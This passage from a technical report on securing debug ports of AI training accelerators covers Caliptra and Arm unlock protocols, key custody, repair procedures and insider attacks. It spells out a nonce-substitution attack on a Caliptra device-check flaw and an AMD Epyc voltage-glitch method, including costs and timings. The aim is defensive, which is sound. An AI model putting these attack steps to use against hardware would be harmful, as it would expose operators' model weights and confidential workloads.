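A scheme called "challenge-response" may not protect against replay. Digi tells engineers to program a response key into the fuses and enter the same key in the debugger. This suggests that the chip may require the same response every time, in which case the key works like a password for each device. A buyer should ask whether the challenge changes between attempts on the same chip.

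### Caliptra's production unlock

Caliptra uses signed messages with a nonce to authenticate requests. The procedure below opens a port on a chip in the PROD or PROD_END state. It starts only if the debug-intent pin was high at reset, and the hardware first erases Caliptra's working secrets, as described in the section on boot order.

The engineer sets a bit that requests a production unlock. To do this during boot, they must also pause the boot at a breakpoint, because Caliptra's ROM could otherwise pass the point where it looks for the bit. The ROM then opens a mailbox, a set of registers through which it exchanges messages with the tool. CHIPS Alliance specifies three messages:

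| Message | Contents, with sizes in bytes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Request, from the tool | Length (4), level (1), reserved (3) | 8 |
| Challenge, from the chip | Length (4), device identifier (32), nonce (48) | 84 |
| Reply, from the tool | Length (4), device identifier (32), level (1), reserved (3), nonce (48), P-384 public key (96), ML-DSA-87 public key (2,592), P-384 signature (96), ML-DSA-87 signature (4,628) | 7,500 |

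P-384 and ML-DSA-87 are signature schemes, explained in the section on signatures below. The length field counts four-byte words, including itself. It is 2 in the request, 21 in the challenge and 0x753 in the reply, which is 1,875 words, or 7,500 bytes.

The exchange works as follows:

1. The tool sends the request, which states the level it wants. If the request is malformed, the ROM reports a failure and ends the procedure.
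2. The ROM returns the chip's identifier and a new nonce.
3. The holder of the private keys signs the challenge, and the tool sends the reply.
4. The ROM reads the stored hash for the requested level. It hashes the two public keys in the reply and compares the results.
5. If the hashes match, the ROM uses those public keys to check both signatures.
6. If both signatures are valid, the ROM records the approved level and reports success.

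The private keys don't have to be near the chip. The engineer's tool can send the 84-byte challenge to a signing service in another building, so the engineer doesn't hold signing authority. An unlock doesn't always require a cable, because the same messages can travel over the chip's internal bus.

The chip stores a hash of each pair of public keys to save fuses. One pair takes 2,688 bytes, so eight pairs would need 21,504 bytes, while eight hashes need 384 bytes.

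The nonce is 384 bits long, so the chance of a repeat is negligible as long as the chip's random number source works. A faulty or manipulated source could produce the same nonce twice and make an old reply valid again. On a production chip, the ROM programs the source's settings and then locks them. These settings include the number of failed health checks that triggers an alert, which is two by default.

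A correct nonce proves that someone signed the reply after the chip issued the challenge. None of the three messages contains an expiry time, so a person could obtain a signature and use it much later, provided the chip kept its power and its challenge. The messages don't limit how long the approved access lasts either, and relocking the chip requires a cold boot. An operator who wants one-hour debug sessions will therefore have to enforce the limit outside Caliptra, for example with a scheduled power cycle.

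### Working out level 3

Each level has its own key hash, and each hash is 48 bytes long. The ROM finds the right one with this formula:

*offset = (requested level − 1) × 48 bytes*

For level 3, the offset is (3 − 1) × 48 = 96 bytes. The ROM therefore reads bytes 96 to 143 of the register bank. If the signatures are valid, it calculates the approved value by shifting 1 to the left by one place fewer than the level number. For level 3, that is two places:

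*1 << 2 = 00000100 in binary, or 4 in decimal*

A level 3 approval sets only the third bit. By default, the first bit opens the TAPs of Caliptra's core and the MCU, so a level 3 approval doesn't open them. The accelerator's designers decide what the third bit opens, partly through the override registers described earlier.

Separate hashes prevent the keys for one level from unlocking another. Someone who holds only the level 3 keys can request level 1, but the ROM will compare those keys with the level 1 hash and reject them. This protection fails if the chip maker programs the same hash for several levels to simplify key management. A reply might then be valid for a higher level than the signer intended, unless the signature also covers the level. CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification says only that the platform signs the challenge data, and the challenge doesn't contain the level. A buyer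 should ask which bytes are signed and whether any two levels share a hash.

Request levels are numbered from 1, but CHIPS Alliance calls the first output bit "level 0", so a request for level 1 grants what parts of the specification call level 0. An engineer who confuses the two numbering systems could assign a powerful debug function to the wrong keys.

Tests should also cover out-of-range requests. Level 0 would give an offset of −48, just before the register bank, and level 9 on an eight-level chip would give 384, just after its end. If the ROM accepted either, it would treat the contents of the neighbouring registers as a key hash. An attacker who could write to those registers could insert a hash of their own keys. An unprogrammed level within the range is safer because its fuses read as zero, and nobody knows how to find keys whose hash is all zeros.

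### A missing device check

Caliptra's reply contains the device identifier, but until recently the code that validated the reply did not ensure that the identifier matched the device being unlocked. *CVE-2026-11836 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how an attacker with access to the signing service could use a token issued for one device to unlock another with the same unlock key hash.

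The nonce prevents the attacker from reusing an old token, so the attack probably works like this:

1. An insider starts an unlock on a production accelerator and reads its nonce.
2. The insider asks the signing service to approve an unlock on a laboratory accelerator, but supplies the nonce from the production one.
3. The service sees a permitted device and signs.
4. The insider sends the reply to the production accelerator, which recognises its own nonce, finds valid signatures and opens the port.

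The signing service can't detect the substitution because a nonce is just a random number. Only the chip can compare the identifier in the reply with its own.

The flaw affects versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 and 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 of Caliptra's core ROM, and versions 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0 of its core firmware. An update can fix the firmware but not the ROM, so a buyer should ask which ROM version the chip contains.

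The Caliptra project gave the flaw a severity score of 1.8 out of 10. That is reasonable for most users, because the attacker must already have access to the signing service and the flaw doesn't affect devices with different unlock keys. The flaw matters more to an AI developer that relies on the service to keep laboratory and production machines separate. If the chip maker uses the same keys for every accelerator of a given model, the flaw could also affect machines at other companies.

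Using different unlock keys for laboratory and production chips would contain the problem even on a chip with the faulty ROM, but the factory has to plan for this before it programs the fuses. The vendor can test for the flaw by signing a reply that has the correct nonce but the wrong identifier, which a sound chip will reject.

### Why Caliptra requires two signatures

Caliptra accepts a reply only if it has both a P-384 and an ML-DSA-87 signature, so an attacker has to break both schemes to forge a reply. P-384 is a form of elliptic-curve cryptography, which engineers have used and studied for decades. But a sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate a P-384 private key from the public key and then forge signatures. ML-DSA is based on a different mathematical problem, for which nobody knows an efficient quantum attack. It is newer, so researchers have had less time to find weaknesses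 in the mathematics or mistakes in the code.

One stored hash covers both public keys. An attacker who had broken P-384 couldn't combine the genuine P-384 key with their own ML-DSA key, because the hash wouldn't match.

An attacker with a future quantum computer could forge a new reply for a chip that is still in service. The attacker could easily obtain the public keys, because every reply contains them in full. An unlock recorded today couldn't be reused, because its nonce will never be valid again. Chip makers have to prepare in advance because the ROM code that checks the signatures can't change after manufacture.

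The second scheme adds little transmission time. The ML-DSA key and signature take up 7,220 of the reply's 7,500 bytes, but sending the whole reply takes only 1.2 milliseconds over the link assumed earlier, excluding protocol overhead.

Other security designs are also moving to post-quantum signatures. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* requires secure boot to use a hybrid of elliptic-curve signatures and SLH-DSA, a post-quantum scheme based on hash functions. IEEE 802.1's *P802.1AReg Support for ML-DSA*, a proposed amendment to a standard for device identities, states that many governments are expected to require post-quantum identities when they buy equipment. Neither document covers debug unlocks, but if a chip used post-quantum signatures for secure boot and only elliptic curves for debug unlocks, an attacker with a quantum computer could target the unlock instead.

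If one employee can use both private keys, that employee can approve an unlock alone, even though it requires two signatures. The next section covers who should hold the keys.

### The simpler manufacturing unlock

A chip in the MANUF state uses a different procedure to open Caliptra's own core. The tool sends a secret token through the mailbox. The ROM hashes the token with SHA-512 and compares the result with a hash in the fuses. The comparison takes the same time however many bytes match, so an attacker can't use the timing to work out the value piece by piece. If the hashes match, the ROM opens the only debug level available in this state. As in production, the debug-intent pin must be high and the hardware erases the secrets first.

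This scheme checks a password, called a token, against a hash stored on the chip. It has no nonce, so anyone who records the token can reuse it on that chip and on any other chip with the same token. CHIPS Alliance chose this simpler method because it seemed sufficient for manufacturing, which takes place early in the chip's life at an authorised company's site.

A reusable token is a fair tradeoff inside a well-guarded factory, where testers may need to open many chips quickly and the chips don't yet hold customer data. It becomes a poor one if a supplier delivers a chip still in MANUF, because the token is then the only protection for Caliptra's core. Giving each chip its own token would limit the damage from a leak.

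### Arm's common protocol

Caliptra's messages work only with Caliptra. Arm's Authenticated Debug Access Control (ADAC) is intended as a common protocol that debugging tools can use with chips from many makers. This description follows version 1.0.1 of the specification (Arm, 2022). Arm warns that the specification's contents may change, so an integrator should ask which version a chip implements.

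ADAC has two main components. The Secure Debug Manager runs on the engineer's computer and collects the credentials, either locally or from a remote service. The Secure Debug Authenticator runs on the chip as part of the boot ROM, an updatable boot loader, or a trusted service that starts later. The authenticator sends a challenge, checks the signed token that comes back, and sets the chip's debug permissions.

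Those permissions are a row of bits, each of which can stand for a different function. Arm's *Authenticated Debug Access Control Specification* (2020), an earlier beta, lists both permissions and scope-limiting constraints among the limits that apply to a request. A certificate can therefore include a permission mask, which shows the most that its holder may approve. Chips typically combine the request with the mask using AND. In a simplified example with four bits, they could stand for secure firmware, accelerator memory, main processor and error logs, in that order:

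- The maker gives a repair company a certificate with the mask 0011.
- The repair company signs a request for 0111, which includes accelerator memory.
- The chip calculates 0111 AND 0011 = 0011 and opens only the main processor and the error logs.

Caliptra gets a similar result with a separate key pair for each level, which needs less code in the ROM. A certificate chain is more flexible because the maker can create new combinations of permissions after the chip has left the factory.

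ADAC uses the challenge to tie a token to one device and one session. Arm prefers a cryptographically random challenge but also allows weaker random values, or a combination of elements such as a serial number and a counter. Arm warns that a predictable challenge could let someone reuse a token. Accelerator buyers should insist on a cryptographically random challenge, because a chip that large can easily include a good random number source.

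Some chips keep the same challenge for more than one attempt. Silicon Labs' *Debug Lock and Unlock Process* describes a device that stores an encrypted nonce when it locks and compares it with the nonce in the token. Engineers are supposed to replace the challenge after each debug session, but if they forget, the old token may still work. Creating a new nonce for every attempt avoids relying on engineers to replace it.

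Chips that support ADAC can authenticate people in different ways. STMicroelectronics says that debug authentication on its STM32 microcontrollers implements ADAC, and the company offers a choice between a certificate chain and a password. The algorithms can vary too. Arm's 2020 beta listed elliptic-curve and RSA signatures but no post-quantum scheme, so a buyer should ask which algorithms the current implementation supports.

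ADAC also leaves out the debug gate, the hardware that enforces the result of authentication. It specifies the messages, certificates and tokens, but a chip could follow the protocol perfectly and still have a single unprotected wire controlling the port.

The other important omission is the security of the connection. In ADAC, the chip authenticates the engineer's computer, but the computer doesn't authenticate the chip, and nothing in the specification encrypts the debug traffic. Arm assumes that using the debug link requires physical access, which isn't true on a server whose BMC can drive the JTAG lines. After an honest engineer unlocks the port, an intruder on the BMC could send commands through it. Caliptra's exchange has the same limitation, since it authenticates the request but not the JTAG commands that follow. The safest response is to disconnect the BMC from the debug lines before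 unlocking, and to keep real weights off the machine until it has restarted with its ports closed.

### Getting the request into a closed chip

An unlock request has to reach the chip while its debug port is closed. Caliptra receives the request through the mailbox behind its TAP. Arm sells a component, the SDC-600, that provides a similar channel through a chip's existing JTAG or Serial Wire Debug (Arm's two-wire alternative to JTAG) connection. Chips without the SDC-600 can use a separate communication interface, which may need extra pins.

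Khor (2017), in *New Arm CoreSight SDC-600 for secure, authenticated debug*, describes how it worked with Arm's earlier certificate software:

1. The debugger opens the channel to the chip's secure processor and asks for the chip's identifier.
2. It sends a certificate that contains this identifier and the permissions it wants.
3. The secure processor checks that the certificate traces back to a key in one-time-programmable memory.
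4. It sets the debug permissions and tells the debugger which ones are now active.

The manufacturer issues an "enabler" certificate to a developer, who then signs a certificate limited to a particular chip and scope. Khor's steps don't include a nonce, so a stolen certificate might open the same chip again until it expired. ADAC, which has since replaced that software, adds a nonce challenge. An older product can therefore have the SDC-600 channel without the newer protection against replay.

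At the end of a session, the debugger has to reset the system to clear the permissions. Similarly, under ADAC, a cold reset of a chip in its secured state should return the port to its default permissions. A warm reset may leave the port open so that engineers can debug the boot process without authenticating again. The chip can close the port temporarily while sensitive boot code runs.

Some implementations also require a reset before debugging starts. *ADAC (Authenticated Debug Access Control)*, from the open-source firmware project Trusted Firmware-M, explains that opening a port on a running chip would put its active production secrets at risk. It therefore expects most chips to authenticate requests in the boot loader. Arm's RSE, a root-of-trust subsystem, instead handles them in a service that runs after boot. According to Trusted Firmware-M's *ADAC implementation for RSE platform*,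 RSE still requires a reset before and after debugging any component that protects confidential workloads. The attestation report should also change while debugging is enabled on such a component, so a remote party could refuse to send it data.

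## Controlling the unlock keys and repairing or returning hardware

If a debug gate has no flaws, an insider's best option is to get a signed unlock, for example by stealing a key, bribing an approver or filing a repair ticket for a fault that doesn't exist. The chip can't distinguish an unlock obtained this way from a legitimate one, so the port's security depends on who holds the keys and how they decide what to sign.

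### The secrets in order of creation

All chips of a design share one raw-unlock token, which the designer creates before any chip is made. According to CHIPS Alliance, software needs only the token's hash to unlock a blank chip until its next reset, so designers should guard the hash as carefully as the token.

During testing, the factory sets up the next secrets, which are the lifecycle tokens and the token for the manufacturing debug unlock. CHIPS Alliance lists eleven lifecycle tokens: seven for unlocking test states and one each for moving to MANUF, PROD, PROD_END and RMA. OpenTitan lets the chip maker choose whether test tokens differ between chips.

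Once the chip reaches MANUF, the factory writes the hashes of the production unlock keys and the firmware signing keys. It also has the chip generate its UDS and request an identity certificate, which an outside authority signs.

| Secret | Usual holder | What a leak exposes | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-unlock token | Chip designer, test factory | Blank chips of the whole design | Only in a new version of the silicon |
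| Test and manufacturing tokens | Chip maker, test factory | Unfinished chips, or a whole batch if they share tokens | None, but they stop working once the chip reaches production |
| RMA token | Chip maker | Full test access to one chip | None |
| Production unlock keys | Chip maker, operator or both | One debug level on every chip with the same key hash | None in Caliptra's reference fuse map |
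| Firmware signing keys | Chip maker; operator for its own firmware | Every chip that trusts the key | Yes, by setting fuses in the field |
| Certificate signing key | Chip maker or operator | Counterfeit chips can pass as genuine | Verifiers can reject the key, but genuine chips then need new certificates |

Production unlock keys deserve the most attention because they are powerful and hard to replace. The fuses have room for 16 hashes of the maker's firmware keys, each with its own revocation bits. The CHIPS Alliance design keeps those bits writable while the chip is running, so a maker that loses a firmware key can revoke it and sign with another. But the factory locks the unlock key hashes, which have no revocation fuses, so if the keys for one level leak, the affected chips will always accept them.

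A chip maker could add its own revocation. CHIPS Alliance reserves 16 general-purpose fuses that makers can program after the chip enters production. The MCU's boot ROM could treat one of these as a list of revoked levels and write zeros to the registers in place of a revoked hash. The maker would have to plan this before tapeout and change how the reference ROM compares the registers with the fuses.

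A simpler precaution is to use different unlock keys for each customer or production batch. A leaked key would then unlock fewer machines, but the maker would have more keys to protect.

Firmware signing keys need at least as much protection as unlock keys. Caliptra's firmware can approve an unlock, so an attacker who stole a signing key could sign a malicious version that approves any request. The attacker would still need the debug-intent pin to be high when the chip starts. Revoking the stolen key helps only after someone discovers the theft.

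The factory may not be a safe place for any of these secrets. OpenTitan's plan for loading secrets into chips doesn't rely on the foundry or the test contractor to keep device secrets or certificate signing keys confidential. It trusts only the chip itself and a dedicated appliance connected to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key without releasing it. The plan also assumes that the foundry and the test contractor don't collude to defeat the step that authenticates new chips, which may be too optimistic if one government can pressure both companies.

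### Choosing who can sign

Trippel and colleagues describe three arrangements for certifying a chip's identity. A company that designs its own accelerators can run the whole process. A company that commissions chips from a maker can receive them without a certificate and sign one when they arrive. A buyer on the open market gets a chip that the maker has already certified. The same differences will probably determine who can hold unlock keys, because the factory has to write the keys' hashes before shipping and an open-market buyer can't change those hashes later.

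If the maker holds the keys, the operator can't lose or misuse them, but it has to trust the maker's staff and security. If the operator holds them, the maker can't open a port on its own, but one of the operator's employees might get both physical access and signing authority. Requiring both organisations to approve each unlock is safer than either arrangement, but it slows repairs.

A production unlock in Caliptra needs two private keys, one for P-384 and one for ML-DSA. If the maker held one and the operator held the other, Caliptra could enforce joint approval in hardware. The operator would have to supply its public key before manufacture. But if a quantum computer broke P-384, whoever held the ML-DSA key could approve an unlock alone.

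Each organisation should keep its key in an HSM and require several people to approve its use (quorum signing). The table shows the tradeoff between security and availability, assuming each approver has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year and a 10% chance of being unavailable when a request arrives.

| Approvals needed | Chance that an attacker controls enough approvers | Chance that a legitimate request can proceed |
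|---|---|---|
| One person | 2% | 90% |
| Both of two people | 0.04% | 81% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 97.2% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 99.1% |

These figures hold only if the approvers are independent, which they may not be. If one administrator manages all five approvers' laptops, that administrator may be able to impersonate three of them. Approvers should therefore work in different teams and use separately managed devices. None of them should be responsible for the training run waiting for the repair.

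An HSM protects the key but can't detect a fraudulent request. On chips that lack the device check described in the previous section, a second person can prevent a swapped nonce by watching the technician read the challenge from the right machine, then sending it to the signing service themselves.

Caliptra's signed replies don't expire, so an operator that cancels a repair after the approvers have signed should restart the chip to make the reply unusable.

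### A log the signer can't alter

The unlock log should be on a system that neither the approvers nor the technicians administer, so that an approver who signs an improper unlock can't delete the record of it. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry invalidates every hash after it. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate all the hashes, so another team should regularly save the latest hash elsewhere.

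Before it releases a signature, the signing service should write a log entry with the chip's identifier, the nonce, the debug level, the repair ticket and the names of the approvers. An auditor can then compare the log with the HSM's own count of signatures. If the HSM has made 41 signatures and the log has 40 entries, someone has used the key without logging the signature.

A signing log can't show what the technician did after the port opened, so the operator needs a debug tool that records every command and sends the record to another machine during the session.

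### Personnel rules in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people with custody of model weights. Everyone completes a background form modelled on the one for US government clearances. For SenL-4 and SenL-5, the employer also interviews the candidate and their references. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

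The draft has separate rules for dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve an action, and two-person integrity, which requires two authorised people to be present in a protected area. Unlocking a debug port needs both, because an approver in another building can't see which machine the technician has connected to, and a colleague in the room may not know whether the repair is necessary.

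The draft leaves each organisation to list the actions that need dual authorisation, emphasising operations that involve protected models or the keys that guard them. Debug unlocks should be on that list. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues recommend enforcing the rule technically, for example by splitting a key between people, rather than relying on staff to follow a written policy. NIST's accompanying text suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

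Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected zones unescorted, so even SenL-4 employees need an escort. On a strict reading, a vendor visit therefore requires two SenL-5 staff in addition to the visitor. This is expensive, but a single escort who has to watch the screen, fetch parts and keep the log will probably miss things.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as governments can, and suggest that government involvement may be necessary. An operator therefore has to assume that some of its vetted staff are working for someone else, which makes dual authorisation more important.

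The draft's network rules make vendor-held keys harder to use. An SL5 network has no outside connections, so an accelerator inside it can't contact the vendor's signing service. Staff would have to carry the challenge out and bring the signed reply back in through the staging area where the operator screens all external data.

The weights are kept in isolated sections called Weight Enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run and interactive coding environments are banned. A debugger that can change memory at will seems to violate those rules. The simplest solution is to move the server to a repair area outside the enclave before anyone unlocks it.

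### Should the maker keep a way in?

One reason to let the vendor keep access is its expertise. The vendor knows what each internal register means and sees failures from many customers, so it can recognise a design error that looks like an isolated fault to each of them. An operator with its own unlock keys may still need the vendor's engineers to interpret what it finds. A small operator may also protect keys less well than the vendor.

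The objection is that a key kept for repairs also works on machines that don't need repair, for as long as those machines exist. A dishonest employee, an intruder on the maker's network or a government with legal power over the maker could misuse it. The customer has no way to check whether this has happened.

A related dispute became public in 2025. In May, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location. In July, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in an August blog post that the company's GPUs have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit any such mechanism. Supporters of location checks answer that a chip can report its approximate location without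 giving anyone control of it.

That argument was mainly about tracking and remote shutdown, so it doesn't settle who should hold debug keys. But Reber distinguished hidden hardware controls from optional features that the user controls. A debug unlock that needs the customer's participation is much closer to an optional, user-controlled feature than one the maker can carry out alone. Buyers should ask NVIDIA which kind of unlock its debug tokens provide.

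OpenTitan's design lets the maker assign a chip to a new owner as well as move it to RMA, but limits what the maker can learn. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, either the previous owner or the maker can endorse the change of owner, and the chip then generates a new random secret for the new owner's identity. This could make hardware usable again after an owner loses its keys, without letting the new owner impersonate the old one.

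For training hardware, vendor-retained access is reasonable if the chip also requires something that only the operator can provide. A second signature from the operator is the strongest option. An open-market buyer who can't get that option can still block debug access by controlling the debug-intent pin, as long as neither the BMC nor any vendor firmware can drive it.

### One repair from fault to return

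Suppose an accelerator in an eight-GPU server reports memory errors that keep crashing a training job. The chip includes the Caliptra Subsystem and is in the PROD state. Suppose also that the maker has assigned debug level 3 to memory diagnostics, and that the maker and operator each hold one of the two signing keys.

1. **Remove the server from service.** The operator stops the job, disconnects the server from the training network and opens a ticket with the accelerator's identifier. Staff collect the existing error logs, since the restart in step 5 will destroy the state in which the chip failed.
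2. **Clear the weights.** The operator deletes the encryption keys, overwrites the memory of all eight accelerators and erases the server's disks. If the faulty accelerator can't confirm the overwrite, its port stays closed and the operator goes to step 9.
3. **Try diagnosis without an unlock.** If the error logs and the maker's standard diagnostics identify the fault, nobody needs to open a port.
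4. **Authorise the unlock.** Approvers at both companies check the ticket, the chip's identifier and the reason for requesting level 3. The technician can't be an approver.
5. **Unlock at the lowest sufficient level.** In the repair area, the technician disconnects the BMC from the debug lines and starts the chip with the debug-intent pin high. A colleague confirms that the challenge comes from the accelerator named in the ticket. A request for level 1, which would open the security processors, should need a new ticket.
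6. **Log the session.** The debug tool records every command. The second person stays until the technician unplugs the cable.
7. **Reset.** The technician sets the pin low, removes power from the whole server and reinstalls signed firmware on every chip that the debugger could have changed. A JTAG scan confirms that the port has closed.
8. **Attest.** The operator checks the accelerator's signed report against the expected firmware and configuration.
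9. **Readmit, return or scrap.** A repaired accelerator goes back into service only if someone other than the technician accepts the report. Otherwise the operator replaces it.

The procedure is slow, but keeping spare servers ready reduces the pressure to skip steps, because the training job can restart on other hardware during the repair.

Step 8 also requires a supported combination of GPU, firmware, driver and confidential computing mode. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists these combinations. For example, NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading Hopper board firmware from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier for operators who use confidential computing. If a replacement board arrives with old firmware, the operator should update that board instead of downgrading the rest of the fleet.

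### When a repair looks like tampering

A GPU can still fail attestation after a legitimate repair. During diagnostics run before a return, NVIDIA uses fuses to permanently disable faulty HBM3 memory channels on certain Hopper GPUs. The GPU can then keep working, and the customer may not have to send it back.

Attestation measures the GPU's physical configuration, so the repair changes the result. Drivers older than r550.127.05 report this legitimate change as a measurement mismatch. NVIDIA lists five affected versions, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, and recommends upgrading the driver. It says the failures don't indicate a security vulnerability. Customers who haven't upgraded can show their security teams the advisory to explain the failures.

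That explanation is risky to accept on its own. An insider who had altered a GPU could also produce a mismatch and cite the same advisory. But a security team that treats every mismatch as an attack will waste time on repaired GPUs and may eventually ignore the alarms.

Upgrading the driver before the repair removes most of the ambiguity. If a mismatch appears on r550.127.05 or later, the memory repair shouldn't be the cause, and the server should stay out of service until someone finds another explanation. On an older driver, the security team should accept the advisory's explanation only if a maintenance record shows that the diagnostics ran on that GPU. The team should then upgrade the driver and repeat the attestation before readmitting the server.

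The advisory also shows that maintenance diagnostics can permanently change a GPU's fuses. The operator should decide who may run these diagnostics and should log each use, even if the diagnostics never open a debug port.

### Parts that leave the building

Returning a part under an RMA and moving it to the RMA lifecycle state are separate decisions. A maker can use an authenticated unlock to examine a returned accelerator while it is still in PROD. The RMA state is final in OpenTitan, so an accelerator that the operator expects to use again should stay in PROD.

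Before shipping an accelerator, the operator should remove its identity from the list of machines allowed to receive weights. Otherwise, a dishonest repair contractor could use it to request data, because a chip in PROD can still produce valid attestation reports wherever it is. Thiergart and colleagues require chip suppliers to pass relevant security terms on to their subcontractors, and a buyer should make sure that repair shops are included.

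If the accelerator is beyond repair, moving it to SCRAP disables it permanently. CHIPS Alliance specifies that Caliptra also erases the secrets stored in its fuses at this point, which protects the UDS better than the temporary erasure during debugging. Flash chips elsewhere on the board need separate erasure or destruction. An operator that can't confirm either should shred the whole board on site.

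A part returned from repair should go through the same checks as a new purchase. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. The operator should also read the lifecycle state again, because a repair shop could return a different chip that is still in the MANUF state.

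## Insider attacks on the gate: firmware flaws, induced faults and fuse reading

An insider who can't get a signed unlock can attack the gate instead. They might exploit a bug in the code that checks whether the port may open, disturb the chip so that the check gives the wrong result, or take the chip to a laboratory and read its secrets under a microscope. Researchers have done all three on commercial chips, though none of the experiments below targeted an AI accelerator.

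### The firmware flaw that opened JTAG on Intel chips

Intel's Management Engine is a small computer built into most of the company's chipsets. It has its own operating system, runs even while the rest of the machine sleeps, and handles most of the traffic between the processor and external devices. Intel signs its firmware. Servers use a version of that firmware called Server Platform Services.

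In 2017, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies found a buffer overflow in the engine's firmware. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than it has set aside space for, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can take over the program. The firmware had a standard protection against this, but the researchers bypassed it. According to Positive Technologies (2017), the flaw let an attacker run unsigned code on the engine, hidden from the operating system and any security software running on it.

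Secure boot could not prevent this, because Intel had written and signed the firmware, and signed code can still contain mistakes.

The flaw also gave access to the engine's debug port. The Register's *Intel's management engine* reported in November 2017 that the researchers had found a way to reach the engine from a USB port, through its JTAG functions. The following August, the team published demonstration code that used the flaw to activate JTAG on the engine's own core (Paganini, *Experts published a PoC code for Intel Management Engine JTAG flaw*, 2018). An attacker who controlled the trusted firmware could therefore open a port that should have stayed closed.

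Exploiting the flaw required local access, which Positive Technologies took to mean using the machine in person or holding credentials for a remote management system. A technician or server administrator would qualify. The JTAG demonstration also required physical access to a USB port, a particular old firmware version, and an Intel software tool that only some manufacturers receive. An outsider would have trouble getting that tool, but a supplier's employee might use it every day. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a compact PC and expected it to work on others with the same family of chips, but they did not show the JTAG step on a server.

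Servers did have the underlying problem, however. Intel (2017) reviewed all three versions of the firmware and published an advisory that November, which listed its Xeon Scalable server processors among the affected products. Intel warned that an attacker could impersonate the engine, which would undermine attestation, and rated the most serious flaws 8.2 out of 10.

Intel released corrected firmware, but to recover fully, owners also had to update a second program so that the machine could receive its platform keys again. Some older versions of the firmware got no fix because Intel no longer supported them. A buyer who plans to keep accelerators for many years should ask how long the maker will patch the firmware that controls their ports.

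A later flaw was in the boot ROM of the engine's successor. TechCentral.ie's *Intel CSME flaw is unpatchable, researchers warn* reports that Positive Technologies considered it impossible to patch. Dark Reading's *Physical Flaws* calls the problem "mostly mitigated" but says an insider or a security expert with physical access could still exploit it. Both descriptions can be right, since new firmware can block known ways to exploit a ROM flaw without removing it.

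The best defence against this class of attack is to give the firmware less control over the port. Caliptra limits what compromised firmware can do by using a debug-intent pin and erasing secrets. Without such measures, one bug in privileged firmware could expose everything behind the port.

### Why old firmware is still dangerous

Positive Technologies pointed out in December 2017 that anyone who could write to the part of flash memory holding the engine's firmware could undo Intel's update by reinstalling an older version, then exploit the old flaw. The older version still had a valid signature, because firmware signatures don't normally expire.

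Rollback protection closes this gap with a counter in the fuses:

1. The maker puts a security version number in the signed part of each firmware release and raises it whenever a release fixes a security flaw.
2. The chip keeps the lowest acceptable number in its fuses.
3. At each boot, the ROM checks the signature and then the number. If the number is too low, it rejects the firmware.
4. Once the new release has proved reliable, the operator or the firmware raises the minimum by programming another fuse.

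The chip can't store the minimum firmware version as an ordinary binary number, because going from 1 (binary 01) to 2 (binary 10) would mean clearing a bit, and a programmed fuse can't be reset. Designers can instead have the chip count its programmed fuses, so 64 fuses allow 64 increases. This limit is why makers don't raise the minimum for every release.

The main weakness is the delay before step 4. Raising the minimum firmware version is irreversible, and an operator whose training job crashes on the new firmware will want to return to the old one. Until the minimum is raised, an insider can also reinstall the old firmware. An operator should therefore set a deadline for raising it and then check the fuse value on every accelerator, because a chip that reports running the latest firmware may still accept the previous version.

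Spare parts need the same check, because a replacement board that has been in a warehouse for a year may still accept firmware that the rest of the fleet rejects. Rollback protection also doesn't protect against flaws that the maker hasn't found, or flaws whose fixes the maker considered too minor for a new security version.

### Inducing a fault in AMD's server processors

Fault injection can defeat code that has no bugs. A chip works correctly only within certain limits of voltage, clock speed and temperature. If the voltage drops for a fraction of a microsecond, a circuit may store the wrong value, and the processor may skip an instruction or get a comparison wrong. An attacker who times the disturbance well can make a chip accept a signature or key that it should reject.

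*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes such an attack on AMD's Epyc server processors. Each contains a small security processor that acts as the root of trust and holds the keys for Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). SEV encrypts the memory of each virtual machine so that the company running the server can't read a customer's data. AMD had said that SEV would protect the data even from a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre.

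The security processor's boot ROM loads AMD's public key from flash memory and compares its hash with a stored value. The researchers replaced the key with their own and briefly lowered the voltage during the comparison. On most attempts the ROM rejected the key or the processor crashed, and their equipment restarted the machine and tried again. Eventually the ROM accepted the key, and the security processor would then run any firmware the researchers signed.

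The attack worked on all three generations of Epyc that supported SEV at the time. It used a $30 microcontroller board, small enough to leave inside a server, and a $12 flash programmer. Preparing the newest processor took less than four hours. After tuning, the average wait for a success was between 13.5 and 46.5 minutes, depending on the processor, but successes came unevenly and the researchers couldn't give a worst case.

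An insider could use this access in two ways. The first abuses SEV's debug commands, which decrypt a virtual machine's memory but are meant to work only if the customer has allowed debugging. The researchers showed on a second-generation Epyc that modified firmware can ignore the customer's choice. Attestation would still succeed, because the customer's measurements don't cover that firmware. The attack is very similar to opening a closed debug port, except that the lock is enforced by software.

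The attack's other use doesn't require physical access to the victim's server. The researchers extracted the keys that prove a processor's identity and could then sign false attestation reports. An attacker could buy an Epyc processor, extract its keys and use them to make a malicious machine look genuine. On older versions of SEV, the attacker might also need the cloud company's signature on the stolen key. An administrator may be able to get that signature.

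AMD acknowledged the findings but didn't give the researchers an official statement. Because the attack targets the ROM and doesn't rely on a firmware bug, a firmware update can't easily stop it.

### Why version-bound keys did not help

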